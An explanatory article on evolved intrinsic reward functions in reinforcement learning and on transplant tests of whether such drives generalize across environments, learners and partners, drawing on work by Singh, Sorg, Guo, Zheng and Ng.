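# Transplanting evolved rewards to test whether a drive is general

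## What an evolved drive is and what a transplant tests

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over time it comes to favor actions that bring more reward in the long run. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. A programmer usually writes the reward function, the rule that determines the reward, by hand. A computer can also search for one by trying many reward functions, letting agents learn under each, and keeping the one whose agents do best by some outside measure. An evolved drive is a reward function found by such a search and then held fixed while an agent learns from it.

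In a transplant test, an experimenter moves an evolved drive from the simulated world that produced it to a different one and trains a new agent with that drive from scratch. If the drive still helps, it probably relies on something more general than the quirks of its first world.

Evolved rewards are modeled on biology. Nature provides organisms with no reward function, as Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, so evolution must have produced intrinsic preferences of some kind. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), Steven Byrnes compares a human with a squirrel. The cortex may run vaguely similar learning algorithms in both, yet each learns to do what is adaptive for its own species. Byrnes attributes this mostly to other parts of the brain, which steer the learning differently, in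 large part through different reward signals.

### Two nested loops

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined the arrangement as two nested loops. The inner loop is a single lifetime, in which an agent starts out ignorant of its surroundings, receives a reward function, and learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. The outer loop stands in for evolution. It scores each lifetime by a separate measure, fitness, and keeps the reward function with the highest average fitness. The agent learns only from the reward, never directly from the fitness score.

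Write $A(r)$ for an agent $A$ that learns from reward function $r$. In an environment $E$, drawn from a distribution $P$, it produces a history $h$, the record of everything it observed and did. The fitness function $F$ turns that history into a number. The optimal reward function is then

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

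or in words: out of the set $R_A$ of reward functions available to the agent, the one whose learners reach the highest fitness on average across the environments. The definition leaves the search method open. Singh and colleagues simply tried a great many candidates, while other researchers breed reward functions or adjust them by gradient methods, and "evolved" is a loose word for all of these.

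The set $R_A$ always includes a reward that directly measures fitness, such as one point per meal for an agent whose fitness is the number of meals it eats. So the optimal reward never does worse than that one for that agent, on average over $P$. It can do better because learners run out of time, or their learning algorithm cannot represent what matters. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent that fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants, but an agent without that understanding benefits from valuing intermediate things such as eating and sex.

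### A reward for opening boxes

One experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a complete example of such a reward. Barriers with gaps divide a 6 × 6 grid into four rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners, giving six possible placements, and they stay there for an agent's whole life. A closed box always holds food. To eat, the agent has to open the box and then eat on the next step, while the box is half-open; after that the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step; at all other times it is hungry.

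The learner uses a simple form of Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, updates the table as rewards arrive, and mostly picks the action with the highest value. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on it. Each could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location, so none could encode where the food was.

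In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. A reward that tracks fitness alone is useless in that first half because the agent is always hungry, so every action brings the same reward. The best reward function the search found gave the agent −0.05 per step in most hungry states but −0.01 when it had a box half-open. This small difference led agents to spend the foodless half learning to reach the boxes and open them, so they were ready to eat when food appeared. An observer might call this play. It had no fitness value at the time, but it raised lifetime fitness above what the best fitness-based reward could achieve.

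When food was present throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the best reward function rewarded opening a box in itself, giving 0.1 if the other box was closed and 0.2 if it was open. It also gave 0.7 for a meal eaten while both boxes were open and 0.3 for any other meal. Agents with the best reward functions ran back and forth between the boxes, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they did not stop to eat.

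### Two explanations for the same success

Singh and colleagues expected an optimal reward to capture regularities across the environments and interactions between those environments and the agent's particular build. Their result seems to contain both, along with something more accidental.

The reward for opening boxes depends on food being in closed boxes, which is true in all six placements, so it should carry over to any world where food needs unpacking. The extra reward for eating with both boxes open also depends on how quickly boxes close. A box takes ten steps on average to close by itself, and the trip to the other box takes fewer than ten, so travelling is better than waiting. Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the closing probability by experiment to make this so. If the probability were 0.5, the average wait would be two steps, while the corners are at least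 five moves apart. Waiting would then be better, and the extra reward could lead an agent to make trips that lose it food. They did not run that variation, but the arithmetic strongly supports this prediction.

The small penalty for being hungry works because the agent's table starts with entries close to zero. The agent counts a reward one step later as worth 0.99 of a reward now, so a penalty of 0.05 on every step forever adds up to −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. Everything it tries therefore turns out worse than expected, so untried actions look better and the agent explores efficiently. If the table started at −10 instead, whatever the agent tried first would look good, and it would stick with that. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal in this setting, as Singh and colleagues note, but it can strongly affect whether a given learner finds that behaviour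 within its lifetime.

An evolved drive can succeed for two reasons. A general drive helps because of regularities that also hold outside its training world (the environments, learners and other agents present during the search). A world-specific reward helps because of accidental features of that world. One reward function can be partly each, as here. A claim that a drive is general should state which set of worlds it covers, since for nearly any drive someone could build a world where it does harm.

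High fitness in the training world cannot show that a drive is general. The search maximises average fitness over $P$ for agent $A$, and a feature that all of $P$ shares counts fully toward that average, whether it reflects something fundamental or an arbitrary setting of the experiment. Testing on fresh samples from $P$ only measures the same average more precisely. Two reward functions that assign the same values in every situation agents reach during the search will have identical fitness scores. The search therefore cannot choose between them, though one may be sensible in other situations and the other absurd. The guarantee that the optimal reward does at least as well as plain fitness also no longer holds if $P$ or $A$ changes, and a drive can do active harm outside its training world.

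One can sometimes work out what each part of a reward function is for by reading it, for example when it consists of seven numbers and the designers provide a footnote. This is much harder when the reward function is a neural network that takes in images or the behaviour of other agents, so researchers have to rely more on experiments.

### What moves and what stays behind

The experiment can change any of three things.

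A transplant to a new environment keeps the same type of learner but changes the physical rules, the layout or the task. The faster closing rate in the boxes world would be an example. A transplant to a new learner keeps the environment and changes the agent: its body, its available actions, its learning algorithm, or limits such as memory and length of life. Starting the table at −10 is a very mild change of this kind, and switching to a learner that plans ahead with a model of the world would be a larger one. A transplant to new partners changes how the other agents behave and the rule that decides who meets whom. The boxes world has no other agents, so this transplant cannot test its reward.

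Two conditions apply to every transplant. The reward function is frozen, because if the search can keep adjusting it in the new setting, success there shows only that the search works in both settings. The learner starts from scratch, because one that keeps its old habits may succeed because of them. The basic measure is how much better the learner does than the same learner trained only on the task's own reward, though a fair comparison needs more controls.

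Transplanting a reward differs from the more familiar practice of moving a trained policy. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward as knowledge about "what" the agent should strive for and a policy as knowledge about "how" to behave. Suppose an agent that has learned to walk to a box in the north-east corner is put in a grid where that corner is empty. Its policy still takes it to the empty corner, but a new learner can use the same reward for opening boxes to find them wherever they are. This is slower, since a reward affects behaviour only through learning, while a policy affects it immediately. A failed policy transfer is therefore weak evidence about the drive behind the policy, because the drive may be general even if the learned habits only suited the original grid.

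An experimenter can transplant a reward function only into a world that supplies its inputs. A reward that depends on whether a box is half-open has no meaning in a world without boxes unless somebody decides what counts as a box there, and that decision can affect the result unnoticed. Rewards that depend on the agent's own state, such as hunger, are easier to transplant. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolved rewards will often depend on features of the agent's internal environment, because these vary less from one individual to the next than the outside world does.

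### Whether a drive is about other agents

Some searches take place in worlds with several agents and produce drives that respond to the other agents. We can then also ask whether a drive's benefit depends on the others being agents at all, which is a separate question from whether the drive is general.

Whether a drive is social is a separate question from whether it is general. A search might find a reward for staying close to others, which helps the learner eat well because others in the training world tend to gather near food. This drive looks social, but it would work just as well if the other agents were replaced by moving markers that drifted toward food. It might even be general, if crowds mark food in many worlds, but it would still be a drive about food. A search might instead find a reward for helping whoever helped the learner before. This drive does depend on how other agents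 respond to the way they are treated. It could still be specific to the training world, if it benefits the learner only because every agent there has the same drive and so returns every favour. Among partners who take the help and leave, the learner would do better without it.

Testing a drive in a new environment or a new learner can show that it is general without showing what it is about. Introducing new partners, or replacing the partners with objects that move in the same way but do not react, tests what the drive is about more directly.

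### Why people interested in human instincts care

Some researchers want to know which innate drives make people social, partly because they hope to build something similar into AI. Byrnes's *Two paths forward*, a later chapter of the same series, describes two routes to safe AGI. One is to reverse-engineer the drives that underlie human social and moral intuitions, probably edit them (less schadenfreude, less lust for power), and install them in machines. By social instincts he means the circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem that leads people to sometimes find altruistic acts motivating, not altruism as a dictionary defines it. Byrnes looks to neuroscience for these drives, but simulation is an appealing supplement. *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, a project announcement, describes a list of more than 60 candidate instincts to implement and test, in the hope that simulated agents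 will behave as if they had values like altruism or honesty. A natural next step is to find the instincts by search instead of starting from a list.

Byrnes himself gives the main reason for caution, which is that an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, so observations of how people turn out do not automatically carry over to it. In the later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he writes that "we can't blithely assume that the same drives will yield the same behaviors." He is in effect warning about a transplant that changes the learner, the environment and the partners all at once. His discussion of what triggers social feelings is especially relevant to the change of partners. He thinks humans have innate detectors for fellow humans, tuned to things like faces, gaits and speech sounds, which reliably respond to family members and not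 to bacteria. People differ in how they respond to cases in between, and some care about the feelings of flies.

The inference from a simulation to human beings is weaker still, because no simulation reproduces the conditions in which human ancestors lived. If a social drive stops working when the experimenter changes the map or the neighbours, it tells us something about the simulator but very little about people. A drive that keeps working across many such changes is a better candidate for one that evolution could also have produced. But human evolution may have produced a different drive that solves the same problem, and finding out which one humans have requires evidence from actual brains and behaviour.

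## Foraging agents: rewards fitted to one learner and one task

The reward for opening boxes worked partly because of quirks of its learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied that kind of dependence directly in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In their first experiment, they kept the world and the task fixed, varied one limit of the learner, and searched for the best reward at each setting.

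The foraging agents' world is a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divide it into three corridors that join only on the left, and a worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The task reward is 1 per worm and 0 otherwise. The agent can see its own position, the worm's position and whether it has just eaten.

### How far ahead the agent can plan

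Unlike the Q-learner in the boxes world, this agent plans. It counts what followed each action in the past, builds a model of the world from those counts, and looks $d$ steps ahead in the model before every move. The value it gives to action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

where $\hat{T}$ is its estimate of how likely each next state is and $\gamma = 0.99$ discounts later rewards. It takes the action with the highest value and picks at random among ties. The longest trip between two corridor ends takes six moves, eating takes a seventh step, and the reward for having eaten registers on an eighth. An agent that looks only three steps ahead often finds that every action is worth zero, so it wanders.

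The search covered rewards with two terms:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is 0.5 if that was two steps ago and 0.9 if it was ten. A positive $\beta_c$ rewards the agent for doing what it has not done recently, which here means walking down a different corridor.

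Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward weights at every planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent does not plan, so the reward has no effect. Between depths 0 and 8, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of look-ahead. From depth 8 on, no reward beat the task reward, because the agent can foresee the meal from anywhere in the grid and already takes the shortest route to it.

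The paper does not list the winning weights for each depth, but they can be expected to differ because the novelty term adds reward on every step. An agent that looks six steps ahead can add up six of these rewards and weigh them against the reward for one worm. Weights that make a two-step planner search sensibly could therefore make a six-step planner keep exploring while food is within reach. At depth 8 the novelty term can only leave the agent's route unchanged or make it worse, so a reward found at depth 3 and transplanted to a depth-8 agent in the same world could at best tie with the task reward.

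### Poor eyesight and short lives

In a second experiment, the agent could plan to any depth but saw a worm only when standing on it. With the task reward, it ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, or roughly two in 200,000 steps. An agent moving at random ate 0.0060 per step, or about 1,200 in 200,000 steps. Sorg (2011) explains in his dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, that the agent with the task reward tends to keep checking the same location because it can't tell from its observations that it has just looked there.

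The best reward weighted food at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, and it raised the rate to 0.0745. An unbounded agent, which kept track of the corridor ends it had checked, reached 0.1153. The agent with the two-number reward therefore reached about 65% of the unbounded agent's rate, even though its planner's model could not predict where the food was.

The novelty term works here as a kind of memory because it depends on how long ago the agent did something, which the agent itself does not track. An agent with its own record of the corridors would benefit much less from it. Sorg and colleagues did not test giving the first agent the same information as an observation rather than a reward, which would help show how much of the gain came from motivation and how much from information.

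A short lifetime can reverse what the best reward encourages. In a fishing world from Sorg's dissertation, eating a worm counts 0.04 and eating a fish counts 1, however long the agent lives. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm to the pond without eating it, which a Q-learner with a good reward needs about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored eating worms and punished eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would not live long enough to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored eating fish and punished eating worms.

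Sorg compares such rewards to the fear of snakes, an example he takes from Samuelson and Swinkels. People are bad at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones, and a mistake can be fatal, so a fear of all snakes is useful. An animal that could identify every snake correctly would gain nothing from fearing them all and would miss some opportunities because of it.

The best reward can stay roughly the same when a learner's limits change. Sorg and colleagues also trained a Q-learner to swing up a two-jointed arm, and varied how finely the learner divided the arm's positions and speeds. At every resolution, the best reward they found was roughly the height of the arm's tip minus 0.1, and it helped at all but the coarsest.

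### The same learner in two worlds

Sorg and colleagues also ran a small transplant to a new environment. They first built a world with a dark room in the middle, covering two squares that the agent could not tell apart. With the task reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, wrongly predicting that it would come out on the other. They then searched over rewards that combined terms for food, the agent's recent prediction error at a given point, and rarely tried actions. The best weights were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, respectively. The large negative weight on prediction error kept the agent out of places it could not model, so it took the long way round.

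Instead of a dark room, the second world had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The agent modeled its next position as independent of the worm's location, so it misjudged the fan and tried to push past it. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward in this world too, then tested each world's best reward in the other. They also tested a reward with rounded weights (0.25, −1 and 0.05) in both worlds.

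| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both rewards worked almost as well in each other's world, and the rounded version performed similarly, so the exact weights hardly mattered. But the learner was the same in both worlds, and each world had one patch that this learner modeled badly and a detour around it. The reward corrected for that flaw in the learner. If the only path to the worm ran through the dark room, a weight of −0.963 on model error might well keep the agent from eating at all.

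Sorg argues that rewards should generally carry over better than policies do, because a reward affects behavior through the agent's model of its current world, and that model changes when the world does. He also shows how this can fail. For any policy $\pi$, one can define a reward of 0 for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and −1 for every other action. The optimal behavior under this reward is $\pi$ in any world, so transplanting the reward has the same disadvantages as transplanting the policy. How far a reward can carry over therefore depends partly on its inputs. The rewards for the dark room and the fan could not refer to particular squares, so they could not encode a route.

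### Food, shelter and a change of sign

In the experiments so far, the task was always to eat. Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, changed the task but kept the learner and the physical world the same. Their agent lives in a similar three-corridor maze that also contains a shelter. The shelter breaks with probability 0.1 per step and stays broken until the agent returns to it. Each task is defined by two numbers between 0 and 1: a bonus for eating and a penalty for every step with a broken shelter.

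The agent has a perfect model of the maze and the task, but it plans only two steps ahead, using 500 simulated runs per decision. Its reward is the task reward plus $\theta(1 - 1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of steps since it last visited its location. A positive $\theta$ makes the agent favor places it hasn't visited recently, while a negative $\theta$ makes it stay where it has just been.

Guo and colleagues found the best $\theta$ by brute force for 100 combinations of bonus and cost. These are some of the values:

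| Bonus for eating | Shelter cost 0.1 | Shelter cost 0.5 | Shelter cost 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.92 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | −0.74 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.52 | −0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

When food matters most, the agent should search the corridors, and when the shelter matters most, it should stay close to home. The change between the two is abrupt. Across the grid of 100 tasks, 57 of the best values are positive and 43 are negative, and none lies between −0.58 and 0.30. Their average, about −0.07, is a very weak aversion to exploring and is not close to the best value for any task.

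A search that used only food-heavy tasks would produce a drive to explore that looked general in every food-heavy test. But it would push the agent the wrong way once the shelter mattered more, even with the same maze, body and planner.

### Keeping the old reward or starting again

Guo and colleagues then gave agents a random sequence of 200 tasks and compared four ways of handling the changes. A conventional agent planned with each new task reward. A second agent started each task with the task reward alone and adjusted $\theta$ as it went, using a gradient method that shifts the reward to improve performance on the task. A third did the same but began each task with the $\theta$ it had reached by the end of the last. The fourth learned a mapping from tasks to values of $\theta$ and used it to choose a starting value for each new task.

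The agent that kept its old $\theta$ did better than the one that started again when tasks lasted 50 steps on average, but worse when they lasted 500. Guo and colleagues explain that an old value helps if the next task is similar and hurts if it is different, and that longer tasks give the agent time to fit its reward more closely to the task it is about to leave. Two tasks drawn at random from their grid need opposite signs about half the time, so this closer fit often hurts.

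An agent that starts from zero has little time to find a useful value in a 50-step task. The inherited value probably also changed so little within each short task that it stayed near a compromise across many of them. If so, the short tasks come closest here to testing one fixed reward, though they are not a strict transplant because the agent never stopped adjusting.

The mapping did best at all three task lengths tested (50, 200 and 500 steps), and the conventional agent did worst. To build the mapping, the agent stored each task's bonus and cost with the $\theta$ it had reached by the end, then estimated $\theta$ for a new task from similar old ones. After 50 tasks the mapping had the right overall pattern but was much too smooth. For a bonus of 0.5 and a cost of 1.0, it gave −0.08, where the best value was −0.98. For a bonus and a cost of 0.1 each, it gave 0.18, which has the wrong sign.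 It still provided a better starting value than the alternatives, and the agent could correct that value during the task.

They repeated the comparison in a simulated computer network, where a separate agent at each node decided where to send packets of data. The tasks differed in how much delay, lost packets and power use counted towards the reward, in where packets were headed, or in both. When destinations changed, the mapping also received the destination probabilities as inputs. The mapping performed best in all three conditions. An earlier method that stored and reused policies came second when only the task reward changed, the case it was designed for.

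The network result is weaker evidence about drives than it may seem. Each node's reward had a separate weight for every combination of packet destination and action, and Guo and colleagues point out that this is enough to represent any policy. The mapping could therefore have been transferring something close to routing tables.

One NeurIPS referee of *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* also wanted a comparison with reward shaping, which adds bonuses without changing the optimal policy. Without a mapped version of shaping, it is hard to tell whether rewards are especially good to transfer or whether other kinds of stored knowledge would work as well. The researchers replied that earlier work had found shaping to be a special case of their approach and to perform worse in planning agents, but they agreed that a more careful comparison would be useful.

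### Reading a failed transplant

If a drive stops helping when it is moved to a new learner, the new learner may lack the limit that the drive made up for. The drive might still help agents with that limit across a wide range of worlds. This can be tested by imposing the old limit on the new learner, for instance by restricting a deep planner to three steps, and seeing whether the benefit returns. A successful transplant is also ambiguous, since the old and new learners may share the limit.

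A reward can stop working well after a change much smaller than a switch to a new kind of agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested 5,196 reward functions in a grid where an agent has to drink before it can eat. They ranked the rewards by how well a Q-learner did on the real task, then changed only its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Each score was an average of only ten training runs, so noise may account for some of the disagreement, but it cannot account for all of it. When they retrained agents 1,000 times with one reward that had done well at 0.8 and badly at 0.99, the gap was still large.

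*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward by watching an agent behave. For a wide class of methods, the inferred reward may favor the wrong behavior once the rules of the world change. Many methods also cannot guarantee that the reward transfers to a different discount factor, even a very similar one. The theorems do not apply directly to evolved drives, because these rewards come from observation rather than a search for fitness, but they concern the same problem, that a reward fitted to one setting may be wrong in others.

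### A rule that takes the task as input

No fixed $\theta$ can suit both the food-heavy and the shelter-heavy tasks, but a rule that maps each task to a reward can, which makes the rule a better candidate for a general drive. Formally, the rule is still a single reward function with the task as an extra input. Animals seem to have something similar, since hunger changes how attractive food is. In a transplant test, the experimenter would freeze the rule and let the reward it produces vary with the task.

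Guo and colleagues did not run that test. Their new tasks came from the same range as the old ones, and the agent kept adjusting both the mapping and the reward. A stricter test would be to learn the mapping from one part of the grid, freeze it, and try it on tasks well outside that part. A rule with enough inputs can amount to a list of stored answers, and testing it on tasks like the old ones would not reveal this.

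Their rule also doesn't depend on the learner. It suits an agent that plans two steps ahead, but an agent that could see the whole maze would not need the bonus for any task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method in which a teacher tailors the reward to the learner's current policy. However, the teacher already knows the optimal policy for the task, and that knowledge isn't available to evolution.

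Language models can now produce rewards for a much broader range of tasks by reading a description of each task and writing the reward function as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that do this for simulated robots, training a policy with each reward and then revising the code. One recipe was tuned on four tasks but still beat the method it came from when the researchers left those four out of the comparison. However, the recipe carried over as a way of searching for rewards, since the system wrote and revised new ones for every task. High scores were also a poor guide to whether the movement looked natural. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

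## Rewards moved to new bodies and new learning algorithms

The foraging rewards had only two or three adjustable weights, so an experimenter could find good values by trying many. Zheng and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function and trained it over many simulated lifetimes. Then they froze it and used it to train new agents, some with different actions and some with a different learning algorithm.

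### A reward function with a memory

A lifetime in these experiments consists of many episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, and the agent starts the next one with its current policy. The reward function is a recurrent neural network, so it carries information from each step to the next. At every step it receives the agent's latest situation and action, the task reward, and a signal for whether the episode has ended. It isn't reset between episodes, so the reward for reaching a square can depend on everything the agent has done since the start of its life. As before, the agent learns only from this reward.

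The search judges a reward function by the lifetime return, which is the task reward $r$ added up over all $T$ steps of a life, with later rewards discounted slightly:

$$G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

If the search scored each episode separately, it would count an episode spent trying a bad object only as a loss, even when the information helps in every later episode.

The search improves the reward with a meta-gradient, an estimate of how a small change in the reward network's weights $\eta$ would change the policy weights $\theta$ that the agent learns and, through them, its lifetime return.

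1. The program draws a task and gives a new agent a random policy.
2. The agent acts for a few steps and collects rewards from the network. It then shifts its policy toward the actions that high rewards followed: $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$, where $J_\eta$ is the intrinsic reward it expects in an episode and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift.
3. Different rewards would have produced a different shift, so $\theta'$ depends on $\eta$. The program calculates this dependence, written $\nabla_\eta \theta'$.
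4. The agent acts with its new policy, and the program records how much task reward follows each action.
5. The program adjusts $\eta$ so that step 2 would have made the more successful actions more likely.

As a formula, the adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{\text{life}}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta \theta_t\,\big]$$

The last factor is the effect of the reward on the policy. The middle factor is the effect of the policy's weights on the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the first is the task reward from that step on.

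An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of $\eta$ through every policy update in a life, which can mean thousands. Zheng and colleagues traced it through five at a time. In the simplest of their worlds each update used four steps, so five updates covered about 20 steps of a life that could last 500. That is too short a window to reveal the benefit of exploring now for the sake of episodes much later. They therefore trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, to predict from the history $\tau$ how much task reward was still to come:

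$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

The first $n$ terms are task rewards the agent actually received, and the last is the network's prediction for the rest of its life.

They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and adjusted the reward 200,000 times.

### Three objects in a room

The transplants took place in Random ABC, a 5 × 5 room with three objects. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps, and a life has 50 episodes. At the start of each life, the program draws a value between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. These values stay fixed for that life. The best strategy is to try A and C once each, then keep going to the better one, and never touch B.

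The trained reward function led agents to do nearly that. In one life, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The reward favored A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried in the second, and A from the third on. It discouraged visits to B throughout. The agent's policy has no memory of earlier episodes apart from what it has learned, so the reward network kept a record of them. When Zheng and colleagues gave the network only the current step instead of the whole history, performance dropped in all their worlds.

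Some of what the network learned applies only to these value ranges. B is worth zero or less in every training life, so if an experimenter made it the best object in the room, the same reward would presumably still keep agents away from it.

The reward trained in another of their worlds is even more clearly specific to that world. The values of A and C swap every 250 episodes, and the reward turned negative for the agent's current favorite a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted quickly when the values changed. Zheng and colleagues did not test this reward in a world where the values swapped every 400 episodes, or never, but there it would disrupt a good policy for no benefit.

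### New actions and a new learning algorithm

In Random ABC, the frozen reward remained useful for three groups of new agents, each changed in a different way. One group had reversed controls, with left swapped for right and up for down. Another had four extra actions for moving diagonally. The third learned by Q-learning, whereas the search had used actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly with the help of a separate estimate of future reward.

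For comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested two methods that carry over a policy instead of a reward. RL² trains a recurrent policy on many tasks so that its memory lets it adapt to a new one. MAML finds a starting policy that a few updates can fit to a new task. With the original controls, the RL² agents did better at first because they already knew how to get around the room, while the agents with the learned reward began with random movements. The agents with the learned reward eventually did about as well as RL² and better than MAML. With reversed controls, RL² and MAML both did poorly. Neither could be applied to agents with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

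Reversing the controls is a small change for a new agent, however, because it starts with a random policy and has not yet learned which button moves it left. If the reward also ignores the buttons, an agent with reversed controls learns just as the original agents did. The test therefore mainly checks whether the reward depends on action labels. It was also a hard test for RL² and MAML, since their pre-training did not include reversed controls. A recurrent policy pre-trained with reversed controls might well have learned to test its buttons first.

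The tests with extra actions and Q-learning are more informative. Q-learning differs from the original algorithm in how it explores and what it stores, so the frozen network had to work on histories from a different kind of learner. But all these agents still lacked a memory of earlier episodes. A learner that had one might gain much less from the reward, just as the foraging rewards stopped helping agents that could plan far enough ahead.

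Every transplant used the same room, the same objects with the same value ranges, and the same length of life. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward is general across learners, within limits, but it did not test whether the reward is general across worlds.

### What a reward depends on

Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to their reward depending on changes in the agent's situation, not on its actions. The search also allowed rewards that depend on actions, since the history they define includes actions. A theorem about reward shaping shows most clearly why this difference matters.

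Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward $r(s)$ for being in state $s$ with

$$\hat r(s,s') = r(s) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state the agent reaches next. Over a whole life, the added terms cancel. The agent gains $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ at step $t$ and loses the same amount at step $t+1$, which leaves only the starting term:

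$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's choices cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The derivation doesn't depend on how actions lead to states, so it holds under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, this is the only change with that guarantee, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number.

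Now suppose that somebody writes the same reward as a function of the state and the action. In a world where action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to $T(s,a)$, that gives $r(s) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$. It pays exactly the same amounts in this world, but it has the world's dynamics built in. If the dynamics change, the agent's total becomes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t) - \Phi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\big[\Phi(T(s_t,a_t)) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big]$$

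The last sum is zero in the old world, but in the new one it rewards the agent for actions that previously led to good outcomes.

This can go badly wrong, as in a corridor of three cells where the agent starts in cell 1. The task reward is 1 in cell 3, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. Button R moves the agent one cell to the right and button L one cell to the left, except that L does nothing in cell 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each cell's potential is the discounted reward for going straight to the goal, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three cells. The potential is zero once the episode is over. Pressing R in cell 1 then gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while pressing L gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. In cell 2, R gives 0 and L gives −0.171.

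These payments fit two descriptions equally well. One is that the agent loses reward when it fails to get closer to the goal. The other is that it loses reward when it presses L instead of R. Nobody could tell the two apart in this corridor, however long the agent lived there. Then an experimenter swaps the buttons:

| Cell and button | Leads to, before the swap | Leads to, after the swap | Payment after the swap, if it depends on the button | Payment after the swap, if it depends on the cell reached |
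|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, R | Cell 2 | Cell 1 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Cell 1, L | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | −0.081 | 0 |
| Cell 2, R | Cell 3 | Cell 1 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Cell 2, L | Cell 1 | Cell 3 | −0.171 | 0 |

If the reward depends on the cell reached, a new agent learns to press L and reaches the goal. If it depends on the button pressed, walking to the goal brings −0.081 − 0.9 × 0.171, or about −0.235, while pressing R against the wall forever brings 0, so the best policy is to stay in cell 1.

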